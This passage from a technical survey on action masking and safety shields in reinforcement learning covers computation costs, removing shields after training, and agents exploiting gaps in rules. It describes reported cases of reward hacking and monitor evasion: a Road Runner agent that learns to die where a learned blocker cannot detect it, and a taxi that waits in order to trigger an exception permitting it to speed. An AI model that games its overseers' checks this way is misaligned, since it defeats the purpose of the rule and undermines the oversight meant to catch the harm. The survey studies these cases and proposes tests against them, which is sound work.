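| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 10.76 (0) | 8.57 (0) | 10.50 (0) |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 6.63 (0.54) | 8.10 (0.18) | 7.10 (0.22) |

On the random grids, the simulator shield prevented every violation, but its agent earned less than a third of the unshielded agent's reward. The reward may have been low because the agent never entered an unsafe state and so could not learn to predict one. He and colleagues suggest this is why its predictions on the grids were poor. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the more general point that exploring unsafe states can help an agent understand its task.

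In the easier cliff task, the latent shield seems to have lowered reward without improving safety, since no version had a violation after training. But the differences in both cliff tasks are smaller than the standard deviations, so they may be due to chance.

### State-space explosion

The time needed to compute a shield depends mainly on the number of states in its model, which grows very quickly as designers add moving objects. One drone on a map of 100 cells has 100 possible positions. Two drones have 100 × 100 = 10,000 combinations of positions, and three have a million. This growth is called *state-space explosion*.

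Designers can limit the model's size by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. Alshiekh and colleagues needed at most 2 seconds to compute each of the shields for their grid worlds, their car and their water tank. Carr and colleagues needed 2 seconds for the maze, with 37 states, and 167 seconds for their largest model, with 5,976 states. These models are small. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

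Snake has too many states for this approach, because the snakes' bodies can bend at every crossing. Könighofer and colleagues estimate that the number of states reachable within h steps grows at most in proportion to

h · l^(nₐ) · l^(nₑ),

where l is the length of each snake, and nₐ and nₑ are the numbers of crossings that the agent and its opponent can reach in that time. With h = 15, l = 10 and three crossings each, this is 15 million. With four crossings each, it is 1.5 billion. Every further opponent adds another factor.

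### Computing the shield while the agent runs

An *offline* shield evaluates every action in every state before training begins. Könighofer and colleagues built an *online* shield, which evaluates only the states that the agent might soon reach. In their Snake game, a snake can choose a direction only at a crossing. While it moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each direction at the next crossing, accounting for everything the opponent might do in the meantime. If the opponent chooses a direction before the snake arrives, the shield can update the result and reuse most of its earlier calculations.

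The researchers timed 200 of these computations for each combination of snake length and horizon. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. The time grew exponentially with the horizon. Near 30 steps, the average was more than ten seconds and the slowest took minutes. The snake's length made little difference.

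For comparison, they cite the offline Pac-Man shield of Jansen and colleagues, which took about six hours to compute with a horizon of only ten steps. The comparison is rough because the games and computers differ. Online shields also don't necessarily need less computing overall. An online shield that took one second per decision would use six hours after 21,600 decisions, and a long training run can involve many more. An offline shield, once computed, only has to look up each answer.

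The main advantage of an online shield is that it doesn't have to compute or store answers for states the agent never visits. This makes it suitable for large or changing environments where decisions are far apart. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of factory robots whose tasks take minutes, which leaves enough time for a horizon of 30 steps. An offline shield for the same factory would take days to compute, because it would have to cover thousands of decision states.

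The method cannot guarantee that a computation will finish in time, so the agent must be able to wait safely. A factory robot can do this by stopping at a junction, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air. For the same reason, designers should judge an online shield by its slowest computation rather than its average.

### When the rule changes

A robot exploring an unfamiliar building discovers new obstacles as it moves, and each one changes the safety rule. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that can see only a small square around itself. On the paper's coarsest grid, the square has 20 × 20 = 400 cells, each of which may or may not contain an obstacle. That gives 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 10¹²⁰, which is too many to compute a shield for each one in advance.

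The researchers instead compute one shield for each cell, as if it contained the only obstacle. When the robot sees several obstacles, the program keeps only the actions that the shields for all those cells permit. Some of these actions can still lead to a position where the robot has no safe action. For example, two shields might both permit driving straight ahead, but at the next position one might permit only a left turn and the other only a right turn. The program therefore blocks driving straight ahead as well. It repeats this check until every remaining action leads only to positions with at least one permitted action.

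Preparing the individual shields took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid, 7 for the medium one and 19 for the finest. In tests on 70 random navigation problems per grid, adapting the shield took on average between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step. Computing a shield from scratch took up to five times as long, and the gap was widest for the finest grid.

These times are still long for a moving robot. In the model, the robot takes a new action every 0.1 seconds, so an update that takes a second would arrive ten steps late. Every shield gives some protection against this delay by treating the area beyond the visible square as an obstacle. If the real obstacles don't move, the robot can safely use the old shield until the new one is ready. It won't drive into something it hasn't seen, though it may be slow to use newly visible free space.

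### Modelling work

Researchers usually report computing time but not how long people spent writing the model. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs a model. They argue that this is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state, and that the effort was worthwhile in their experiments, but they don't report how many hours it took.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the limited use of shields to two practical obstacles. First, most researchers train agents in Python, but Tempest, the leading tool for computing probabilistic shields, ran from the command line. Users had to write their own code to read its output and connect it to the agent. Second, they had to write the model in a specialised language that few of them knew.

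TempestPy computes a shield from within Python and connects it to the agent as a pre-shield or a post-shield. A user supplies the model, the safety rule and a risk threshold, and needs only a few lines of code. MiniGridSafe provides grid worlds with slippery floors, unreliable controls and moving opponents, and generates the model for each world automatically.

In one demonstration, an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. It had a 10% chance of slipping north or south, depending on the slope. Agents with shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training.

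These results show that the generated shields work, but they don't measure how many hours the tools save. Automatic modelling covers only the grid worlds in the package. For any other environment, users have to write a model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. The software also lists every state individually, which limits it to small models.

Masking requires little of this work when the environment already supplies the list of valid actions, as StarCraft II does. If programmers have to write the rules themselves, the amount of work depends on how many actions there are and how often the rules change.

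### From games to physical systems

Masks are common in game-playing agents, and researchers have also applied them to industrial problems such as factory scheduling. Shields have spread more slowly. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2025, reports that researchers first used them in computer games and only recently in robotics and autonomous driving. Its examples include a controller for a continuum manipulator, a flexible robot arm without rigid joints. The article describes this work as the first steps towards real-world use. Another application, mentioned by He et al., is controlling radio access networks, which connect mobile phones to the rest of the phone network.

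Shields are useful to companies that buy a controller from someone else. Verifying a neural network directly requires access to its internal parameters. Corsi and colleagues point out that a shield needs only the controller's proposed actions and a model of the system, so it also works with a controller that the supplier keeps secret.

On public roads, no shield can prevent every collision, because another driver can always hit a stationary car. Krasowski and colleagues explain that designers in such settings often weaken the rule to *legal safety*, which excludes unavoidable accidents caused by others. This makes a guarantee possible, but a car could satisfy the rule and still be in accidents, so a trial should report all collisions as well as those for which the car was at fault.

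All the experiments on learning speed and reward in this section used games or simulations, where the program can pause the world while it computes and can usually give the shield exact readings. Because these conditions hide delays and sensor errors, physical trials need to measure how often the shield misses its deadline, how often the readings contradict the model, how often the shield intervenes, and how much longer the task takes as a result.

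A short trial can answer these questions, but it can't confirm a very low accident rate. To show with 95% confidence that a drone crashes less than once in 10,000 flights, its operators would need about 30,000 flights without a crash. For rare accidents, they therefore have to rely mainly on the proof, and a physical trial is most useful for testing the proof's assumptions.

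## Removing the mask or shield after training

Designers sometimes want to use a mask or shield only during training. Information about which actions are valid may be available in a simulator but not on a physical machine, and a shield may be stricter than the task requires. Carr and colleagues add that a neural network is easier to analyse formally without a shield attached. Removing the mask or shield is sensible only if the agent has learned to choose only permitted actions without it, and in most experiments it hasn't.

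### Why the agent may not learn the rule

An agent never tries a blocked action, so it never receives a negative reward for it. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an unsafe action can then look like a safe alternative. In a deep Q-network, the value estimate for a blocked action is a guess based on other states. If that guess is the highest, the agent will take the action as soon as the shield is gone.

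Policy gradient agents have a similar problem. Take the earlier example with four actions, where all logits start at 1 and the mask excludes a₂. Suppose training raises the logit of a₀ to 4 and lowers those of a₁ and a₃ to −0.5. The logit of a₂ stays at 1 because masked actions get no gradient. The agent picks a₀ 98% of the time with the mask, but if the mask is removed, it picks a₂ 4.6% of the time. Over 20 such decisions, the chance of taking the excluded action at least once is about 61%.

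Shared weights can make this worse. If a₂ is useful in other states, training in those states may also raise its logit where the mask excludes it. Zabounidis and colleagues found that, early in training in Craftax, masked agents gave "descend" a probability of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid, and only the mask stopped them from choosing it.

### Shielded and unshielded training in Snake

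Könighofer and colleagues tested whether agents could learn a safe policy from a shield in their two-player Snake game. A player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by making the other snake crash.

The researchers trained deep Q-learning agents for 270,000 steps in four ways: without a shield, with a shield that blocked turns with more than a 1% collision risk, with an *informed* shield at the same 1% threshold, and with an informed shield at a 50% threshold. An informed shield also gives the agent a reward of −100 for each action it blocks, although the agent never takes that action.

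They did this with two reward structures. The "conservative" agent received 30 points per apple, 100 for winning by eating apples and −100 for a loss or tie, but nothing for cutting off its opponent. The "reckless" agent received only 10 points per apple, 100 for any win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie, which gave it an incentive to get close to the other snake.

All the shielded agents earned more than the unshielded ones during training. But every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training and had each agent play 1,000 games without a shield, and the agents that had trained without one did best and had the fewest collisions. The conservative agent still collided often after training with an ordinary shield or an informed shield with a 50% threshold, but considerably less after training with an informed shield with a 1% threshold. The advantage of training without a shield was even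 clearer for the reckless agent.

The table shows the reckless agent's results over 1,000 games after training. The shield had a 1% threshold in these tests, and no agent lost a game through a collision while the shield was on.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78 | 96 |
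| Shield, 1% | 698 | 906 | 39 | 93 |
| Informed shield, 1% | 776 | 919 | 60 | 98 |
| Informed shield, 50% | 741 | 925 | 45 | 97 |

Removing the shield reduced wins by 208 for the agent trained with an ordinary shield and by 43 for the agent trained without one. The strict informed shield closed a little less than half of the gap between 698 and 870 wins. Each row describes a single trained policy, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but the conservative agent also did better when trained without a shield.

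Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent learned less from the penalties than from real crashes because the penalties applied to turns that could lead to a collision later, not to the move that caused one. The size of the penalty may also have been a problem, since the agent lost 100 points for a turn with a 2% risk, as many as for losing the game. The strict threshold probably helped because it penalised more of the dangerous turns.

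The shield also affected the agents' strategy. All three reckless agents that trained with a shield concentrated on cutting off the other snake instead of eating apples at a safe distance. This works well when a shield prevents crashes but is dangerous without one.

### Removing a mask in a strategy game

In a similar test on their μRTS harvesting task, Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask, then evaluated them without it in episodes of up to 200 steps.

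| Map | Return with mask | Return with mask removed | Actions per episode that selected a cell without a valid unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 |

The agents had learned something about which units they could command. With the mask removed, about a quarter of their choices on the largest map were still valid, compared with 0.3% of random choices. Huang and Ontañón conclude that such an agent "still behaves to some extent". On the three larger maps, these agents did far better than agents trained with penalties, whose returns never exceeded 1. A mask can therefore be worth using even if it is available only during training.

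The invalid actions in this game only wasted time. A drone that tried a forbidden action 150 times in 200 steps would soon crash, even if it did the rest of its task well.

### Switching off the shield gradually

Carr and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They trained agents on six tasks with REINFORCE, a policy gradient algorithm. For the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes, a shield blocked every unsafe action. Training then continued with the shield either switched off at once or applied with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the tasks.

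| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

According to the paper's abstract, agents "remain safe" after initial training with a shield. The figures support this only partly, and only for the gradual switch. After a sudden switch, agents violated the rule in nearly half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes. If the figures after training also cover 5,000 episodes, the final violation rates were about 20% without a shield, 10% after a sudden switch and 0.1% after a gradual one.

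Removing the shield gradually lets the agent occasionally take an unsafe action and receive the real penalty for it. Since the shield still blocks most unsafe actions at first, the agent also keeps reaching the goal and learning from that reward.

### Why the results differ

The most likely explanation is that Carr and colleagues' agents kept learning after the shield was removed. The Snake agents' policies were fixed during unshielded games, and the shield was back on whenever training resumed, so the agents could not learn from crashes that it would have prevented.

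How the shield is removed also matters. Carr and colleagues compared sudden and gradual removal on the same tasks with the same algorithm, and the number of violations after training differed by a factor of 100. The Snake experiments tested only sudden removal.

The two studies also had very different baselines. Carr and colleagues' unshielded agents rarely found the reward and still broke the rule often after training, so even switching the shield off suddenly looked good in comparison. In the Snake study, the unshielded agent won 870 of 1,000 games.

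The tasks may have contributed too. Carr and colleagues used small grid worlds, whereas Snake has far more possible situations. The reckless agent also earned points by getting close to danger. The size of the penalty is a less convincing explanation, because in three of Carr and colleagues' tasks the agent lost 1,000 points for a violation and gained 1,000 for success, and in Snake the penalty for losing also equaled the reward for winning.

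The learning algorithms also differed, but Carr and colleagues say their main findings generally hold for other algorithms, including deep Q-learning. A direct test would be to fade out the shield in Snake while the agent continues to train.

### Newer experiments

In November 2026, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues found a pattern similar to the one in Snake. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, they trained a simulated drone to fly through narrow mazes. The drone learned by imitating an expert controller, not from rewards. A safety filter corrected each proposed acceleration to keep the drone in a collision-free region. The table gives the number of flights out of 108 that reached the goal, with wall collisions in brackets.

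| Training examples | Trained with filter, filter on | Trained with filter, filter off | Trained without filter, filter on | Trained without filter, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 (0) | 78 (6) | 60 (0) | 90 (0) |
| 20,000 | 90 (0) | 54 (0) | 102 (0) | 90 (0) |
| About 83,000 | 96 (0) | 72 (0) | 102 (0) | 102 (0) |

Policies trained with the filter reached the goal less often when it was turned off, and they then did worse than policies trained without a filter. Most of the failed flights ran out of time. All six collisions happened at the same bend and involved a policy from a single training run.

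The zeros in the table are weak evidence of safety, since 108 flights without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 2.7%. The policy trained on 10,000 examples without a filter had no collisions in these flights, but it hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights through other mazes. Adding the filter prevented all of those collisions, but fewer flights reached the goal.

*CBF-RL* (2025) reports that a real humanoid robot trained with an action filter avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without it. Training also added a term based on a control barrier function to the reward, which may explain why the robot did not need the filter. A barrier function can measure how close the agent is to the limit, which is more informative than Snake's fixed penalty of −100. But a successful demonstration does not provide the guarantee that a filter would.

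Other recent work keeps the filter on after training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained with a suitable filter converges to the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays in place afterwards. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) says that using the same filter during and after training is critical, because the agent learns to work with it. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) alternates training on the task with training the policy to imitate the filter's corrections. The method aims to make the policy itself safer, but the paper notes that a policy without its filter lacks the filter's guarantee.

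### Predicting the mask

Zabounidis and colleagues offer an alternative for cases where the true mask is unavailable after training. Their method, *feasibility classification*, trains the network to predict which actions are valid and then uses the predictions as a mask:

1. The agent trains with the true mask. For each action, a small classifier attached to the network's shared layers estimates the probability that the action is valid in the current state.
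2. The true rules supply the correct answer for every action, including those the agent didn't take. The classifiers' errors are added to the training loss, so the network has to learn the features that distinguish valid from invalid actions.
3. After training, the program masks every action whose estimated probability of being valid is 0.5 or less.

Some errors matter more than others. If the classifier wrongly excludes an action that the agent would almost never choose, little changes, but excluding its preferred action could ruin the policy. The training loss therefore gives each action a weight of

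π(a|s) · |log π_true(a|s) − log π_pred(a|s)|,

where π_true is the policy with the true mask and π_pred is the policy with the predicted one. The program then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In Craftax, the largest network scored 43.2 with predicted masks when it trained with this weighting, compared with 21.2 when it trained with a standard loss that concentrates on hard-to-classify cases.

Agents that trained with a mask but no classifier performed far worse when they lost the true mask. They scored −0.9, which is what an agent gets if it loses nine health points and achieves nothing. Even in the simple MiniHack task, their score fell from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3.

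Zabounidis and colleagues compare the agent's score of 43.2 with predicted masks to the 43.9 of an agent trained without any mask, a difference of 2%. The first agent scored 48.8 with the true mask, so relying on predictions reduced its score by 11%. In another test, an agent trained with a classifier but without a mask did about as well with predicted masks. The true mask therefore mainly speeds up early learning, and designers who can run a billion training steps could do without it.

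The method suits validity better than safety because mistakes about validity usually do little harm. The classifiers were about 99% accurate, so if errors were independent, at least one of the 43 predictions would be wrong at about 35% of steps. Most invalid actions in Craftax do nothing, so the agent can try again, whereas a drone that flies into a building may not be able to.

Safety is also harder to predict than validity, because it can depend on what happens many steps later. Designers could train the classifier on a shield's decisions and set the probability threshold for permitting an action above 50%. The higher threshold would let fewer dangerous actions through but block more safe ones. The shield's proof would no longer apply, because the classifier only approximates the shield.

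### How to test whether a shield can be removed

Designers who are considering removing a shield should test the agent in a simulator first:

1. **Train three groups of agents.** One trains without a shield, one with a shield throughout, and one with a shield that fades out while training continues. Each group needs several training runs with different random seeds.
2. **Freeze the policies and test each with and without the shield.** Violations should be counted separately from reward. Freezing matters because an agent's behaviour can keep changing as it learns, as it did in the Pong experiment of Saunders and colleagues.
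3. **Record what the shield would have blocked.** During the unshielded tests, the shield can run in the background without intervening. With a mask or pre-shield, the agent never chooses a blocked action, so an intervention rate of zero means nothing. Designers should instead measure the probability that the policy gives to blocked actions before masking.
4. **Start some tests close to danger.** A shielded agent has little experience of such states. The tests should also include gusts of wind, sensor errors and opponents that behave differently from those in training.
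5. **Run enough tests for the accident rate that matters.** Confirming a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a violation.
6. **Repeat the tests after any further training.** A new policy may choose actions that the old one avoided.

Designers can remove the shield if a violation would only waste time and tests show that the agent performs well enough without it. If a violation could injure someone, the shield should stay on even if the agent passes every test, because tests can't replace the shield's proof of safety.

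## Whether agents exploit gaps in the rules

A shield that stays on enforces the rule its designers wrote, which may not cover every way of causing the harm they meant to prevent. If causing that harm increases an agent's reward, the agent might learn to do it in a way the shield permits.

### The argument

An agent penalised for one plan may switch to a similar plan that avoids the penalty. This problem is called the "nearest unblocked strategy", after an entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment. The entry's example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. When it plans to give people heroin, the programmers add a penalty for that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise the known drugs, and it starts to research a new one that isn't on their list. Later it considers paying humans to administer the heroin.

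Applied to a shield, the argument has four premises:

1. **The shield leaves the task reward unchanged.** Alshiekh and colleagues draw a clear boundary between the shield, which handles safety, and the agent, which handles optimal behaviour. Whatever made a blocked action profitable can therefore still make similar actions profitable.
2. **The agent maximises reward over the permitted actions.** Training only approximates this, but it pushes in that direction.
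3. **The harmful action was profitable.** This is likely when designers add a rule after seeing an agent misbehave. As *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out, the agent probably attempted the banned behaviour because it scored well.
4. **The most profitable permitted action does the same harm.** The rule misses this action, and no harmless action earns as much.

If all four are true, a well-trained agent will cause the harm without breaking the rule. The first two are true of most shielded agents, so the argument usually depends on the third and fourth.

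### A robot and a flowerbed

Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a garden, and its reward depends only on how fast it arrives. It earns 10 for driving through the middle of a flowerbed, 9 for cutting across the edge and 7 for staying on the path.

| Rule | Route the robot learns | Reward | Damage to the flowerbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Middle | 10 | Yes |
| The middle is forbidden | Edge | 9 | Yes |
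| Only the path is permitted | Path | 7 | No |

Forbidding the middle costs 1 point and the robot still crushes flowers. Permitting only the path costs 3 points and prevents the damage.

A rule against touching any part of the flowerbed would have the same result here, but the two rules differ when the garden changes. If someone plants vegetables beside the path, the flowerbed rule lets the robot drive over them, while the rule that permits only the path does not. If someone builds a harmless shortcut, only the flowerbed rule lets the robot use it. Arbital favours whitelists, such as the path rule, for AI systems in general because nobody can foresee every bad option a more capable system might come up with.

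### When the argument fails

The argument fails if the harm brings no reward. A drone gains nothing by hitting a power line, so if its designers forget to include power lines in the rule, it has no reason to seek them out. It may still hit one on its shortest route.

The fourth premise can also be false. If the edge route earned only 6, a robot that could not use the middle would choose the path, even though the rule has a gap.

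In some environments, designers can describe the harm completely. Arbital gives the example of noughts and crosses, where someone who forbids an agent to play in the centre can check every other square and be sure that none is equivalent. A shield has a similar advantage when its rule is defined by an outcome. If the robot must never be on the flowerbed, the algorithm works backwards from every cell of the bed and covers all the ways of getting there. The robot can then find a gap only if the designers left out some other harm or if the labels or the model are wrong.

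An agent may also not be capable enough to find the substitute. In the heroin story, the AI thinks of each new plan after becoming more intelligent. A rule that has worked on one agent may therefore fail on a more capable one.

In a comment on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that maximising a goal while ruling out some bad solutions "looks totally doomed", so he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build such a system. Shielded reinforcement learning is close to this design, since it combines a reward maximiser with a list of exclusions. But its designers mostly use it to prevent harms such as collisions, which are much easier to define than human happiness.

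### Where the gaps are

The flowerbed can illustrate three kinds of gap:

- **The rule omits a harm.** It forbids the middle of the bed but not the edge.
- **A label can be fooled.** The rule covers the whole bed, but the robot's camera mistakes soil under fallen leaves for the path.
- **A sequence of permitted steps does harm.** The rule lets the robot touch the edge once per trip, and after a hundred trips the edge is flat. Or the rule allows the shortcut when the robot is late, and the robot waits until it is late.

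Small risks that a probabilistic shield permits at every step can add up in the same way. A safety game looks ahead over whole sequences, but only for the outcomes that its specification names. (A further gap opens when the environment violates the abstraction, because the basic shield then permits everything.)

### Road Runner

The clearest documented case is one of the Atari experiments by Saunders and colleagues. In Road Runner, the agent controls a bird chased by a coyote and scores points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote. The researchers counted any death on the first level as a catastrophe. The bird can easily avoid dying there by running away.

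But the agent can gain by letting the bird die at exactly the right time. It then repeats part of level 1, where it earns more points than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. Researchers already knew that agents discover this trick, which Saunders and colleagues call the Score Exploit.

The Blocker, the classifier that replaced the human supervisor, stopped the usual version of the trick, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Videos showed the bird moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to detect the danger because this position looks unlike the others in the game.

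The agent had found a gap in the labels, not in the rule, which covered every death on level 1. It received a penalty only when the Blocker intervened, so a death that the Blocker missed carried no penalty and still earned the extra points.

The researchers looked through the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained it. The average death rate fell by 95%, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Without oversight, it was 0.005. One fix was not enough, because the agent had found different weaknesses in an even earlier version of the Blocker during preliminary experiments.

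The Blocker in Pong did not have this problem, even with an agent that had trained on a version of the game that rewarded it for entering the forbidden zone. That zone is easy to recognise, whereas the bird can die in many different-looking situations.

### A merchant in the forest

*On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni) describes a gap in a hand-written rule. A program called a *normative supervisor* uses a set of rules to determine which actions are allowed in the current state and removes the others, much like a pre-shield. The agent is a merchant who crosses a forest to a market and earns rewards for extracting resources such as wood, picking them up and delivering them.

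The rule was meant to prevent deforestation, but at first it only stopped the merchant from picking up wood while already carrying some. The merchant obeyed the rule and arrived with one piece of wood, but it still cut down trees whose wood it could not take, because cutting itself earned a small reward. After the researchers extended the rule to cutting, the merchant used only one tree.

This is weaker evidence of exploitation than the Road Runner case. The merchant did not need to find a new strategy, because its best route without the rule already included cutting trees. The supervisor blocked part of a profitable behaviour but still allowed the part that did the damage.

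A second rule in the same game shows how relaxing an overly strict rule can create a gap. The strict version barred the merchant from areas where bandits attack, which kept it at home because every route out crossed one. A weaker version only required the merchant to hand over its goods if attacked. The best route under this version goes through both dangerous areas, although the merchant could have avoided one of them. The researchers worked out that route by hand, so it shows what the rule allows, not what an agent learned.

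### Waiting for an exception

An agent can also arrange for a rule not to apply. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, trained a simulated taxi to collect a passenger and drive to a building. The taxi may not speed unless it is late, and it counts as late when it is carrying a passenger in the evening.

The agent learns separate estimates of future violations and future reward. At each step, it keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward. Like a shield, this method prioritizes following the rule over earning reward, but the agent learns the filter from experience.

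In one version of the task, the taxi lost no points for time spent before collecting the passenger. After two million training steps, it waited until evening to pick up its passenger and then drove fast. It committed no violations and earned 140.5 points, the highest reward possible. Speeding cut the penalty for each step from 1 point to 0.5, which saved about 4.5 points over the trip, and this gain of about 3% was enough for the agent to learn to use the exception.

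Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*, meaning that the agent follows the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose. Every step is permitted, since the taxi may wait, carry a passenger in the evening and speed when it is late.

The thesis also presents six small constructed cases. In one, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule, so it waits at a stop to pick up extra passengers and then speeds. A policy that only maximises reward behaves correctly in one of the six cases. But in three of the others it breaks the rule outright, so the result does not show how often an agent that obeys the rules would look for exceptions.

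Alcaraz tested three remedies. The simplest one minimises violations first, then minimises the use of exceptions that the agent brought about itself, and only then maximises reward. It was correct in four cases. Two extended versions, which also require information about the agent's goals, were correct in five and six cases. Alcaraz chose both the cases and the correct answers, so the remedies still need testing on problems that someone else designed.

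It is unclear how common norm avoidance is. *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) says that methods for teaching agents norms often face it, yet the thesis says that it has gone mostly undetected. One of the thesis's examples shows only an incentive to avoid a norm, not an agent doing so. It comes from *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), in which Pac-Man may not eat ghosts unless an orange ghost is next to him. Eating ghosts earns points, so Pac-Man would gain points by approaching the orange ghost on purpose. However, the supervisor in that work acts on behaviour the agent has already learned, so the agent is no longer learning and cannot discover the trick.

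According to Alcaraz, norm avoidance does not arise in research on safe reinforcement learning because its constraints usually have no exceptions. The water tank's rules have none, but some shields' rules do. The repaired rule for the mine pump, for example, requires the pump to run when the water is high unless there is methane. If pumping reduced the agent's reward and the agent could influence the ventilation, it would have a reason to let methane build up.

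### Exploitation or accident

Harm that a shield permits does not prove that the agent was looking for a gap. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) gives another example from Pac-Man. A rule that stops Pac-Man from moving onto a vulnerable ghost is not enough to protect the ghosts, because a ghost can also move into Pac-Man and be eaten. The paper adds a rule against standing still when this could happen, but even then Pac-Man may eat a ghost. An agent with no interest in ghosts could still eat one this way.

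In Road Runner, the death rate spiked a few times before the agent learned to exploit the Blocker. Reward fell when deaths rose, so Saunders and colleagues regard these spikes as ordinary failures of the Blocker. The agent also found the exploit by chance, while exploring at random, but then repeated it because it earned extra points.

Designers can use this difference to tell the two apart. If the agent is exploiting a gap, the harm should become more frequent as training goes on, and episodes with the harm should earn more reward than those without it. The best test is to remove the extra reward and retrain the agent. If driving across the edge of the flowerbed earned 6 instead of 9 and the robot still did it, the cause might be poor steering. A wider safety margin could solve that problem, but a robot that gets extra reward for crossing the edge would learn to drive just outside the margin,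 wherever the designers put it, and would crush any flowers growing there.

Unsafe proposals that a post-shield keeps replacing do not count as exploitation, because the harm never happens while the shield is on.

### What nobody seems to have tested

There is little evidence of exploitation, and none of the cases above involves a shield computed from a temporal-logic rule. Road Runner used a learned classifier, the merchant a supervisor that judged one step at a time, and the taxi a learned estimate of violations. Neufeld and colleagues derived temporal-logic rules for the merchant but did not run them as shields because the software was still under development. For computed shields, the closest result is the power-management test described earlier, where the permitted risks added up to far more than the limit.

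Most experiments with computed shields could not have revealed exploitation, because causing harm in them also lowers the reward. The delivery drone loses points when it crashes, and the snake loses the game. In real tasks, harm can leave the reward unchanged. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes a car whose reward depends only on arriving with enough fuel, while its safety rule covers only collisions. The car may accept a small risk to avoid a detour that uses a lot of fuel.

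A direct test would use a shield whose rule is known to omit a particular harm. One group of agents would earn more reward by causing that harm and another would not, and researchers would compare how often each group caused it. In a task as simple as the flowerbed, the first group would almost certainly cause it more often. It is much less clear how often real specifications contain gaps that agents can exploit for reward, how much training agents need to find them, and how quickly the number they find grows with their ability.

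Some designers assume that an agent will exploit a shield if it can. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), the shield learns about its environment while it runs, and the agent chooses both what to do and what the shield should infer from the data. The program hides some information from the agent, which "could otherwise engage in cherry-picking" by directing the shield to rely on measurements that make a risky action look safe.

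### Testing for gaps

Designers can search for gaps with an agent that tries to cause harm. In the garden, they would give the robot a point for every flower it crushed and train it in a simulator with the shield on. Any score above zero would reveal a gap. The Pong test was milder because its agent had learned to seek out the forbidden zone in earlier training, whereas an agent that still earns points for harm while the shield is running has more reason to keep searching.

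A score of zero only means that this agent found no exploit in the time it had. The Road Runner exploit appeared after 16 million frames, so a test of 10 million frames would have missed it.

Agents that seek out catastrophes can also make a learned blocker cheaper to train. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe and N is the number of catastrophes that the classifier needs to see. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about four and a half hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days. An agent that looks for trouble keeps ρ low, and it may also find unusual catastrophes that an ordinary beginner would not.

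The test needs a measure of harm that is independent of the shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* counts falls into lava and captures by the opponent, which are the events its shields are built to prevent. These counts can show whether a shield works, but they cannot reveal a harm that the rule omits. The merchant's supervisor would have reported no violations while trees were being felled, so the designers should count felled trees. They should also count every time the taxi speeds, even when an exception applies. In Road Runner, the researchers noticed the exploit because they counted actual deaths instead of relying on the Blocker's judgement.

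People can also look for gaps by reading what a shield blocks and why. A shield is typically a table with thousands of entries, which nobody can check by eye. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn it into small decision trees at three levels:

1. The first tree sorts states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe. In one example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7. The state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, so some actions are too risky.
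2. The next tree explains which actions the shield permits. Here only braking is safe, because the obstacle is less than 5 metres away.
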